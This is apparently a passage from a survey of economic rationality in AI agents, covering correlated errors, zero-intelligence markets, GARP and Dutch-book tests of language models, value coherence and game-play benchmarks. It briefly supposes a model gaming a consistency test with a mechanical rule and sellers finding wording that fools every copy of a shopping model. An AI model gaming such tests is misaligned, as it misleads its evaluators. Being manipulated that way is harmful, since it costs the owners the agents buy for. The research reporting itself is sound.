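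When actions are strategic substitutes, players' responses to each other's errors stabilize the total more than individual results. Suppose firm 1 always produces 0.5 more than its best response and firm 2 always produces 0.5 less. They settle at outputs of 5 and 3. The price is 4, as the Nash equilibrium predicts, and neither firm could gain more than 0.25 by changing its output. But firm 1 earns 20 and firm 2 earns 12, whereas the model predicts 16 for each.

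Markets may also contain a mixture of careful and careless agents. In *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality*, Haltiwanger and Waldman (1985) found that sophisticated agents, who forecast others' behaviour correctly, have more influence than their numbers would suggest when actions are substitutes. When actions are complements, the disproportionate influence belongs to naive agents, who don't forecast correctly. In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989), they found the same effect of naive agents in macroeconomic models with complements.

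The linear model shows why. Suppose some news raises $a$ by 1. Naive agents expect the average to stay the same, so they raise their own actions by 1. Sophisticated agents correctly predict the change in the average and respond to that too. If a share $s$ of agents is naive, the average rises by $1/[1-(1-s)b]$.

| | All naive | Half naive, half sophisticated | All sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
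| Complements ($b = 0.9$) | 1.00 | 1.82 | 10.00 |
| Substitutes ($b = -0.9$) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

When agents' actions are complements, replacing half the naive agents with sophisticated ones moves the outcome only 9% of the way to the fully rational prediction, because the sophisticated agents know that the naive ones will hardly adjust and so adjust little themselves. When actions are substitutes, the same replacement moves the outcome 66% of the way, because the sophisticated agents offset the others' mistakes. A model that assumes rationality can therefore predict well under substitutes but badly under complements, even if half the agents are sophisticated in both cases.

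### When mistakes cancel, and when copies share them

The most favourable case for a modeller is one in which many agents make mistakes that cancel out. Hadfield and Koh consider AI agents that shop for people. When an agent makes a mistake, its owner gets the wrong goods. If many agents make mistakes, prices may also stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh say that prices cannot be distorted in this way if markets are large, so that each consumer has little effect on prices, and if the agents' mistakes are independent and average zero. Owners whose agents make mistakes still get the wrong goods.

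Independence is a strong condition. Suppose $n$ AI shoppers misjudge how much to buy, with errors that average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two shoppers' errors. The variance of the average error combines $n$ variances with $n(n-1)$ covariances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left[\frac{1-r}{n} + r\right]$$

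With 10,000 shoppers and independent errors, the average error has a standard deviation of $0.01\sigma$. If the errors have a correlation of only $r = 0.1$, it is about $0.32\sigma$. Adding shoppers then hardly reduces it, because the variance of the average can't fall below $r\sigma^2$. Even with a million shoppers, the standard deviation would be no lower than with ten whose errors are independent.

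Copies of one AI model are likely to have highly correlated errors, because they share the same trained parameters and tend to misread the same product page in the same way. Human shoppers also share biases, but they are not exact copies of one another. Developers can make the copies of a model vary their answers at random, but averaging those answers removes only the random part of the error. If each copy's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, $r$ is the fraction of the error's variance that comes from the shared part.

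Competition between AI companies lets some errors cancel across models. Suppose each error has variance $\sigma^2$, errors have a correlation of $\rho$ among copies of the same model and are uncorrelated between different models, and model $k$ serves a share $w_k$ of a large market. The variance of the average error is then about $\sigma^2 \rho \sum_k w_k^2$. If three models have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the sum of the squared shares is 0.38, so errors cancel about as well as they would with 2.6 equally popular models, however many people use them. Less will cancel if errors are also correlated between models, which may happen when developers train them on much the same text.

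Shared errors are especially damaging when actions are complements, because the average action moves by the average error divided by $1-b$. With 10,000 agents, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $b = 0.9$, the standard deviation of the average action is 0.01 if the agents' errors are independent and 0.32 if the correlation between them is 0.1.

A bias that runs in the same direction for every agent doesn't shrink as the number of agents grows. Hadfield and Koh mention that AI agents might systematically favour certain marketplaces, or that a third party might manipulate their choices. If a seller finds wording that fools one copy of a model, it will probably fool most of the others. However, Hadfield and Koh also cite Dai and Koh (2024), in which the gap between people's preferences and AI agents' choices lowers market prices. This can leave consumers better off even after accounting for the agents' mistakes.

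Independent errors that average zero can still distort a price if the price depends on the extreme errors rather than the average. Suppose an item is worth exactly 100 to each of nine AI bidders. Each bids its own estimate of the value, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 90 and 110, and the winner pays its bid. The winning bid averages 108, and adding more bidders raises it further. If the nine bidders were identical copies with the same error, they would all bid the same amount. The price would still vary but would average 100, so correlation removes the bias in this auction.

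Forecasting errors raise a similar problem. In *Rational Expectations in the Aggregate*, Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989) compared models in which every agent's expectations are correct with models in which expectations are correct only on average. They found that the equilibria typically differ systematically. Suppose farmers plant a crop only if they expect a price above 10, and the price will be 9.5. Nobody plants if they all forecast correctly, but a quarter of them plant if their forecasts are spread evenly from 8.5 to 10.5, even though the average forecast is still correct.

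### Near-optimal play that is far from equilibrium

In repeated games, agents who give up very little payoff can behave completely differently from the equilibrium prediction. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

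Suppose they play ten rounds and each follows grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. Each player gets 30 points. The best reply to grim trigger is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32. Each player therefore gets 2 points less than the best reply would earn, or 0.2 points a round, so the two strategies form an epsilon-equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ per round.

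Yet in every Nash equilibrium the players defect in all ten rounds. Suppose an equilibrium included some cooperation, and take the last round in which anyone might cooperate. A player who defected in that round instead would gain 1 point if the other defects and 2 if the other cooperates. The other player can't punish this, because both were going to defect in the remaining rounds anyway, and a player who defects always gets at least 1. So no equilibrium can include such a round. The Nash prediction is therefore 10 points each, a third of what the grim-trigger players get. In a 100-round game it is still a third, while the gain from a final defection averages only 0.02 points a round.

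In *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980), Roy Radner proved a general result of this kind for industries like Cournot's. If an industry lasts long enough relative to its number of firms, epsilon-equilibria can sustain a cartel of any given duration. Suppose the two firms form a cartel in which each produces 3, giving a price of 6 and profits of 18 each, and both threaten to go back to producing 4 if either cheats. Over ten rounds, the most profitable way to cheat is to produce 4.5 in the last round, which gains 2.25, or 0.225 a round. If each firm overlooks gains of up to 0.25 a round, the price can therefore stay 50% above its equilibrium level of 4 for all ten rounds, whereas in a single round the same tolerance can move it by at most a sixth.

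Radner also found that when there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every epsilon-equilibrium is close to the competitive outcome, partly because cheating becomes more tempting. A cheating firm could raise its profit for that round by only an eighth if two firms shared the cartel profit equally, but could roughly triple it if ten firms shared the same total.

An agent's behaviour can depend on when it weighs its losses. Over a whole ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates to the end loses an average of 0.2 points a round by not defecting in the last one. A player who reconsiders just before the tenth round chooses between 3 points and 5, so cooperating loses 2 points in the one round left. An AI agent that commits to a plan at the start could therefore behave very differently from one that plans afresh each round, even if both ignore losses of the same size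 per round.

Cooperation can also arise between players who never overlook a gain. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) considers two players, Row and Column. Column believes there is a small probability $\delta$ that Row can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Column's previous move. The paper proves that the number of rounds in which either player defects can't exceed a limit that depends on $\delta$ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game.

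The proof depends on Row's reputation. If Row defects after Column has cooperated, Column learns that Row is not a tit-for-tat player, and both then defect until the end. Column can test Row by cooperating until Row first defects. Suppose that Row plays tit-for-tat with probability $\delta = 0.1$ and that a rational Row would defect in all ten rounds. If Row is rational, Column loses 1 point by testing rather than defecting throughout. If Row plays tit-for-tat, Column gets 30 points by cooperating and only 14 by defecting throughout, a gain of 16. On average the test gains Column $0.1 \times 16 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0.7$ points, so defecting throughout is not Column's best response. A rational Row has good reason to cooperate during the test, since defecting brings a small immediate gain but ends a profitable relationship.

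With these payoffs, a rational Row is certain to imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than $6/\delta + 2$ rounds remain, which is 62 rounds when $\delta$ is 10%. A 1,000-round game therefore has over 900 rounds of cooperation in any equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for both players. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last much longer.

Cooperation can persist even when Column knows that Row is rational, if Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row keeps playing tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column pretends to be fooled because that yields a higher payoff. But the kind of irrationality that players suspect matters. If each player suspects only that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, rational players can cooperate until near the end of the game, but equilibria without lasting cooperation also exist.

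*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Andreoni and Miller, reports experiments in which this reputation model predicted behaviour well. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that players can also cooperate in equilibrium when the number of rounds is almost, but not quite, common knowledge. These results make the all-defection forecast fragile for AI agents, because anyone dealing with unfamiliar software has reason to suspect that it might be a simple script.

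### Rational outcomes without rational traders

Competitive markets tend to be more robust to irrational agents than games are, and some predictions about markets hold even if no agent is rational. *Irrationality proofness* (2013) concludes that rational agents usually gain from the presence of irrational ones in a competitive equilibrium, but not necessarily in games.

Gary Becker showed in 1962 that demand curves slope downwards even if consumers choose at random, provided they stay within their budgets. Suppose many consumers each have \$100 and divide it at random between bread and other goods, with every division equally likely. On average they spend \$50 on bread, so they buy 50 loaves each when a loaf costs \$1 and 25 when it costs \$2. A rational consumer with utility $\sqrt{xy}$, where $x$ and $y$ are the quantities of bread and other goods, always spends half her money on bread.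 Random consumers therefore buy the same amount on average as these rational consumers at every price. Becker concluded that downward-sloping demand supports the "as if" irrational view of households just as well as the "as if" rational one (quoted on the blog Fresh Economic Thinking).

Becker's result does not extend to welfare. In the same example, if the random shoppers have the rational consumer's tastes, their haphazard spending hurts them as much, on average, as losing 21% of their income. A model that assumed rationality would predict their demand for bread perfectly but greatly overstate how much they benefit from what they buy.

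Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, extended the idea to the double auction, a market in which buyers make bids, sellers name asking prices, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an ask. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that the work grew out of a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. Students wrote trading programs and wanted to compete against one written by their teachers, so Gode and Sunder wrote one in a single line of code. Each seller asked a random price between its cost and 200, and each buyer bid a random price between 0 and the item's value to it. These "zero-intelligence" traders had no memory, learned nothing and did not try to maximise profit.

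The published experiments used six buyers and six sellers. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that they covered five different patterns of supply and demand. Gode and Sunder compared business students, random traders that could not trade at a loss, and random traders without that constraint. They measured allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that traders achieve. The students and the constrained random traders both reached about 99%. The unconstrained random traders were less efficient, and their prices did not settle. Gode and Sunder were so surprised by the results that they spent months looking for bugs in their software.

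Efficiency is high partly because the auction makes the most wasteful trades unlikely. Suppose the equilibrium price is 84. The traders lose some of the possible gains if a seller with a cost above 84 takes the place of one with a lower cost. A seller with a cost of 90 may well do so, but the loss is small. A seller with a cost of 180 would cause a much larger loss but will rarely find a buyer who bids enough. Gode and Sunder also analyzed a simplified version of the market mathematically and found that its expected efficiency never fell below about 80%.

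Later research narrowed these findings considerably. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat deny that prices converge in the random traders' market. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for a simple program that learned from past offers which prices others would accept. A little learning was therefore enough to match people on this measure. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten showed that even the average price can differ significantly from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric.

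The efficiency result also depends on a detail of the auction. In Gode and Sunder's version, each trade cancelled all outstanding bids and asks, so the remaining traders kept drawing new random prices. In *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011) simulated 200 random traders under this rule and obtained an average efficiency of 91%. When offers stayed in place and each trader could make only one, average efficiency fell to about 50%.

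Gode and Sunder attributed the ban on losing trades to market discipline, but Gjerstad and Shachat regard it as a form of individual rationality. A market can prevent buyers from spending money they don't have, but it can't prevent a buyer with \$500 from paying \$300 for something worth \$200 to them, because the organisers don't know how much the buyer values it. On this view, the experiment shows that markets need only a little rationality from traders, not that they need none.

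This objection has less force when the traders are AI agents. An owner who knows that an item is worth \$200 to them can set a spending limit of \$200, and payment software can enforce it however badly the agent bargains. If all the agents in a double auction had such limits and many chances to trade, an economist could reasonably predict, without assuming that the agents were good at bargaining, that they would achieve most of the possible gains. Predicting the price of a particular trade, or how much each owner would gain, would still require evidence about how the agents bid.

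## Are one AI model's choices consistent enough to be described by a utility function?

Economists can test whether an agent's choices fit a utility function without knowing what the agent wants. They offer it goods at different prices, record what it buys, and look for purchases that contradict one another. They have run such tests on children, monkeys, rats and pigeons, and since 2023 on language models. Models that reason before answering are usually more consistent than models that don't, but rewording a question or changing the role a model plays can bring contradictions back.

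### Looking for contradictions

Suppose an AI agent has \$10 to spend on coffee and tea. When coffee costs \$1 a packet and tea costs \$2, it buys 2 packets of coffee and 4 of tea. When the prices are reversed, it buys 4 of coffee and 2 of tea. Each time, it spends the full \$10 when the other bundle would have cost \$8, so it could have bought the other bundle and had \$2 left to spend. If the agent always prefers to have more, no utility function fits both choices.

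Contradictions can also run through a chain of purchases. Write $p_t$ for the prices at purchase $t$ and $x_t$ for the bundle the agent bought. The agent directly reveals a preference for $x_t$ over $x_s$ if it bought $x_t$ when it could afford $x_s$, that is, if $p_t \cdot x_s \le p_t \cdot x_t$. It reveals a preference indirectly if a chain of such comparisons leads from $x_t$ to $x_s$. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that whenever an agent reveals a preference for $x_t$ over $x_s$, directly or indirectly,

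$$p_s \cdot x_t \ge p_s \cdot x_s$$

In other words, the agent never buys $x_s$ when the bundle it prefers would have been cheaper.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function exists that all the purchases maximise. An equivalent condition is that one can find a utility level $u_t$ and a positive value of money $\lambda_t$ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases

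$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

If a bundle cost \$2 less than the one the agent bought, it must be worse by at least the value of \$2. In the example, (4, 2) would have to be worse than (2, 4) and (2, 4) worse than (4, 2), which is impossible.

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so economists also measure how badly an agent fails it. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index counts a rejected bundle only if it cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the agent spent. The index is the largest $e$ that leaves no contradiction. In the example, the rejected bundles cost 80% of the money spent, so the contradiction remains for any $e$ above 0.8 and the index is 0.8. If the agent really prefers (4, 2), it could have bought that bundle for \$8 the first time instead of paying \$10 for something worse, so it wasted 20% of its budget. Because the index measures waste in money, it avoids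 the problem that an inferred utility function has no natural zero.

### What the index misses

A short test is easy to pass. Suppose an agent has no preferences and divides its \$10 at random at each of the two sets of prices, with every division equally likely. It contradicts itself only if it spends less than a third of its money on the cheaper good both times. This happens one time in nine, so the agent passes eight times in nine.

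The index also reflects only the worst contradiction. Even if the agent's next hundred purchases added no new contradictions, its score would still be 0.8. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Random prices make such ties extremely unlikely.

Low scores are ambiguous too. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) explains that a violation of GARP may mean that an agent with stable preferences chose badly, or that its preferences changed between choices. If an AI agent's owner stopped liking tea between the two purchases, the agent would score 0.8 without making a mistake.

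### Dividing a budget

The best-known test of this kind on a language model used GPT-3.5, a now long-outdated model. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) told the model to act as a human decision-maker and divide 100 points between two goods at each of 25 randomly drawn sets of prices. Depending on the version, the goods were two risky assets, payments today and in a month, money for itself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times and also gave the tasks to 347 people.

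GPT-3.5's average efficiency index was between 0.997 and 0.999 in all four versions of the test, while the human averages ranged from 0.963 to 0.985. The test was long enough to detect random choices, since 99.9% of simulated agents that chose at random violated GARP.

The scores fell sharply when Chen and colleagues changed how they presented the task. They had originally stated prices as "1 point = X units". When they switched to "Y points = 1 unit" and kept the budgets the same, the average scores dropped to between 0.698 and 0.901. When the model had to pick from 11 bundles instead of dividing the points freely, the averages were between 0.780 and 0.908. People's scores also fell, but by less.

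Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions to the original choices, and the fitted parameters may explain why the model was so consistent. The weight on one of the two goods was between 0.50 and 0.52 in every version, and the curvature parameter was between 0.46 and 0.52. If both were exactly one half, the utility function would be equivalent to $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, and an agent could maximise it by dividing the points in proportion to the number of units each point buys. If a point buys 2 units of meat or 3 of tomatoes, for example, the agent puts 40 points on meat and 60 on tomatoes. GPT-3.5 may therefore have applied much the same rule to the numbers in each prompt, without having any particular attitude to risk, waiting, strangers or meat. Chen and colleagues suspect that it fell back on patterns common in its training text, such as an equal split, when a task looked unfamiliar.

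A test with two goods and 25 rounds is also fairly easy. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, analysed an experiment in which 154 people chose among three goods in 50 rounds. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, and the average index across all 154 was 0.870. Comparing a model's score on an easier test with human scores on a harder one would therefore be a mistake.

The role a model is given may also affect its consistency. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's scores hardly changed when they told it to act as someone of a particular sex, age, education or ethnicity. But Andrews reports that Wen (2025) found that models complied with GARP much less when prompted to act as specialists, such as economists or biotechnology experts. Businesses often give their AI agents such roles, so testing a model without one may overstate how consistent the deployed agent will be.

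### Choosing between gambles

Economic models with uncertainty require more than GARP, because they assume that agents maximise expected utility. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms:

- For completeness, they asked each question twice with the options in opposite order, for example \$100 today or \$105 tomorrow, and checked that the model chose the same option.
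- For transitivity, they asked about every pair among three options and looked for cycles.
- For continuity, they offered \$20 for certain or a gamble between \$30 and \$10, and raised the chance of \$30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. A consistent model should switch from one option to the other only once.
- For independence, they checked whether a preference for \$30 over \$20 survived when both options carried the same 33% chance of paying \$10 instead.

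Models that generated reasoning text before answering satisfied the axioms more often, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues concluded that using models without reasoning in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded". With reasoning on, the small open model Qwen3-4B switched from the safe option to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value exceeded that of the safe option. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar result from Liu and colleagues (2024), in which models chose almost completely rationally with written reasoning but sometimes ignored the probabilities without it.

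The continuity and independence prompts included an instruction for the models to maximise their monetary gain. The results therefore show how well a model pursues an assigned goal, but provide little evidence about whether it has a stable attitude to risk of its own. For many commercial agents, the ability to pursue an assigned goal is more relevant.

The completeness test could not separate indifference from the preferential gaps that Thornley described, because the models could only answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent". An agent with a preferential gap has no preference between two options, and still has none after one of them improves slightly. To find a gap, researchers would need to raise the \$100 to \$101 and see whether an undecided model stayed undecided. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines "completeness" differently, as the probability that a model's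 answer is one of the options offered, so a model that chose "A" or "B" at random would get a perfect score.

Tak and colleagues also found that, for every model tested, the lowest price at which it would sell a mug was on average below the highest price it would pay for one. People usually do the opposite, demanding more to give up a mug than they would pay to get one, so they miss some worthwhile trades. An AI agent that actually traded at the models' prices would be open to a money pump, since someone could keep selling it a mug and buying the mug back for less.

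Most of the models also preferred to bet on drawing a red ball from an urn they knew was half red rather than from one with an unknown mixture. Economists call this ambiguity aversion and often treat it as a departure from expected utility, but the choice alone could also mean that a model expected fewer than half the balls in the unknown urn to be red. A single probability would fail to explain a model's choices only if it also preferred the known urn when betting on the other colour.

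### Beliefs that add up, and beliefs that guide decisions

An expected utility maximiser needs coherent probabilities as well as coherent preferences. If its probabilities contradict one another, a bettor can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets at the agent's own odds on which the agent loses whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that no Dutch book exists if and only if the agent's probabilities fit some probability distribution. Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) built Dutch books and money pumps against language models, then tried to remove the weaknesses by processing the models' answers.

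Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated how much a bettor could extract. They gave 15 models a stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. Each question went to a separate session, as if it came from a different user. In one case a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor could bet on the small fall, bet on the small rise and bet against the combination, with a third of a dollar on each, and be certain of winning

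$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.8167 - 0.4000 - 0.3833) \approx 0.011$$

or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

The guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2 cents per dollar against GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. The models differed far less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones also tended to forecast better. Even GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar named the company, added a news headline or asked about two stocks together. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold.

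A model can also state coherent probabilities and then not act on them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked models how likely a patient was to have a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked them to choose an action for the same patient. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about the diagnosis, then among patients with the same stated probability, the model's actions should not help predict who is ill. If a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of illness but recommends treatment only for the group that turns out to be ill more often, it must have used information that its stated probability left out.

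An agent that reported random probabilities and acted at random would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a model shifts towards actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill as its stated probability of illness rises. Neither test requires the researcher to know the model's utility function, and both allow for some randomness in its choices.

Across four medical settings, the models' actions revealed information missing from their stated beliefs, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. An economist who knows a strong model's utility function should therefore be able to approximate its decisions fairly well by putting its stated probabilities into the expected utility formula.

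### Do larger models have more coherent values?

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) disputes a claim by Mazeika and colleagues (2025) that language models have coherent values, and that these become more coherent as models grow. Mazeika and colleagues gave models forced choices between two outcomes, drawn from a list of 510 that covered subjects as varied as fitness and legal rights for AI systems. They found that the choices were transitive and stable under repetition, and that a utility function could represent them. Ajayi and colleagues object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases.

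The researchers took 100 of the outcomes and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable. They then had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, reversing the order of the options in half the trials. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same alternative. Slides from the researchers' laboratory, MINT, give an example in which GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between human happiness and saving an alligator's life. At two points on the ladder, the model became less likely to choose human happiness when that option improved.

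The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models never made such a reversal. Each comparison covers a whole ladder and one alternative.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning improved coherence at every model size, as in Tak and colleagues' experiments. The middle-sized model was the most coherent, so coherence did not rise steadily with size.

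These percentages are only a rough guide to how incoherent the models are. One small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. If a model were evenly split at two neighbouring steps and answered independently each time, chance alone would produce a dip between them about 44% of the time. The experiments used settings that minimise random variation, so chance probably matters less than this. On the other hand, a model that always saved the alligator would pass, even if it ignored how much happiness was on offer.

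A utility function can fit a model's choices well overall but poorly in places, so both groups can be right. Most pairs from a list of 510 varied outcomes are probably far apart in value, so a utility function can predict most choices even if the model often misjudges close ones. Ladders consist of close cases, and economists usually care about these because they want to predict how an agent will respond to a slightly higher price or a slightly better offer. A utility function that correctly ranks a car above a sandwich may still be useless for predicting how the agent will respond to a 2% rise in the car's price.

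The disagreement about size is harder to resolve. Three models from one family are weak evidence against a general trend, but Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) also give reason to doubt it. They ran classic experiments on human biases with several families of models and found that answers to questions about preferences became more irrational as the models got larger. The effect of reasoning has much better support than the effect of size.

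### Training models to be consistent

Developers could also train models to contradict themselves less. Andrews proposes generating many artificial choices and penalising a model by 1 minus its efficiency index, or by the profit a bettor could guarantee against its probabilities. This training doesn't require correct answers, because the contradictions are in the model's own responses. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies the idea to probabilities and reports training experiments in which an adversary learns which bets to offer.

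Consistency can also improve as a side effect of training for something else. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for forecasting real outcomes and found fewer contradictions between its forecasts.

Aguiar and Kashaev warn that penalties of the kind Andrews proposes may disturb training in unexpected ways, and that the efficiency index is very sensitive to the design of the test. A model could also learn to score perfectly by following a mechanical rule, such as always spending half its budget on each good. This rule would poorly serve an owner who dislikes one of the goods.

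Aguiar and Kashaev instead trained a forecasting model on artificial shoppers that satisfied GARP, and used it to predict the choices of the 154 people in the three-good experiment. The training reduced prediction errors by 31% one round ahead and by 17–18% over horizons of five to fifteen rounds, even though only 13% of the people satisfied GARP. Utility maximisation can therefore usefully describe agents who often violate it. Whether it improves predictions of AI agents' choices as much remains to be tested.

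### Consistent choices, different goals

Consistent choices don't show that an agent reasons, or that its goal is a good one. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* applies GARP to the worm's feeding choices and finds that it behaves as if it were maximising utility. Andrews points out that the probabilities and the utility function behind a model's perfectly coherent choices "could be terrible".

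Even if a model chooses consistently under one prompt, the same utility function may not describe its choices under another. Tak and colleagues told models to imagine feeling various emotions, which only modestly reduced their compliance with the axioms but greatly changed their attitude to risk. Models told to imagine mild fear never gambled, while Qwen3-4B gambled more when told to imagine anger, even when the gamble was worth less on average than the safe option. If an economist measures a model's risk aversion under one prompt and a bank then deploys the model with a prompt that stresses caution, the measured utility function may predict the agent's choices badly, even if those choices are consistent with each other.

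## Do AI agents play close to equilibrium in games?

An agent with consistent preferences can still play games badly, because its best choice depends on what the other players do. In experiments from 2026, capable language models usually found the best response when researchers told them how an opponent reasoned, but often failed when they had to infer this from the opponent's past moves. The models also differed greatly in how much they cooperated. Whether that cooperation was irrational depends on the models' goals, which can be determined from few of the experiments.

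### Distance from equilibrium and depth of reasoning

One way to judge play is to calculate how much the players could gain by changing their strategies. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, do this for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let $A$ be the table of payoffs to the row player, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the row and column players choose their actions. The exploitability of this pair of strategies is

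$$\max_i (Aq)_i - \min_j (p^\top A)_j$$

The first term is the most the row player could earn against $q$. The second is what the row player would earn with $p$ if the column player responded as well as possible. The difference equals the sum of what the two players could gain by switching strategies, so it is zero only in a Nash equilibrium. Nie and colleagues divide this difference by twice the range of payoffs and count an answer as a success if the result is below 0.10.

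In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In equilibrium, both show heads half the time. If the row player shows heads 60% of the time, the column player can gain 0.2 by always showing tails. Payoffs have a range of 2, so the score is 0.2/4 = 0.05, which counts as a success. A row player who always shows heads scores 0.25 and fails.

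Another yardstick is the number of steps a player thinks ahead. In a guessing game that Rosemarie Nagel studied in 1995, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In the level-k model of this game, level-0 players don't think about the others, and their guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and guesses 33. A level-2 player expects level 1 and guesses 22, a level-3 player guesses 15, and further steps lead towards 0, the Nash equilibrium. In general, a level-k player chooses the best response to level $k-1$:

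$$a^{(k)} = BR\big(a^{(k-1)}\big)$$

Teo (2026) notes in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that Nagel's players guessed 36.7 on average. Against them, a guess of 24 would have beaten the equilibrium guess of 0, so the most rational guess was not the one closest to equilibrium. Teo also cites an experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) in which language models guessed around 18, which is closer to equilibrium than the human average but too low to win against people.

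A single guess can be a poor measure of reasoning depth. In Teo's experiments, the largest model, Qwen 2.5 32B, guessed 44.4 almost every time. That is two steps of reasoning if level 0 means guessing 100, but less than a third of a step if level 0 means guessing 50. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, found a similar flaw in a bargaining game that earlier researchers had used to measure depth. A level-0 player claims some of the items, a level-1 player claims the rest, and a level-2 player claims the same items as the level-0 player, so the claim alone can't distinguish level 0 from level 2.

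### Remembered solutions and computed ones

Language models may play famous games well only because textbooks contain the solutions. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), Teo argues that models retrieve these solutions instead of computing them, and predicts that the models will deviate from the theory in unfamiliar games.

Nie and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, solved well-known games perfectly when the prompt named them. When the games were unnamed and had random payoffs, it succeeded in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five, even though the researchers counted the best of four answers. A player who always picked the action with the best worst-case payoff would have succeeded in 72% of the two-action games. Adding three solved examples to the prompt cut the model's success rate in two-action games from 34% to 10%.

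Training helped considerably. After Nie and colleagues trained the model on solved games with two or three actions, it succeeded in 61% of games with five actions. When they rewarded it for low exploitability without showing it any solutions, it averaged 37%, but the three training runs ranged from 14% to 58%. Neither method worked on random games with twelve actions. The test understates what some agents can do, because the model had to write out the probabilities itself. An agent that can run code could call a standard linear-programming routine, which solves all of these games exactly.

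Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and found that they hardly adjusted as a game went on. In one game, four players each received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Each token contributed to a common pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and reduce their contributions by 0.91 tokens a round, whereas the models' average contribution rose slightly at every size. Even when the prompt marked the final round, the largest model almost always contributed its usual amount.

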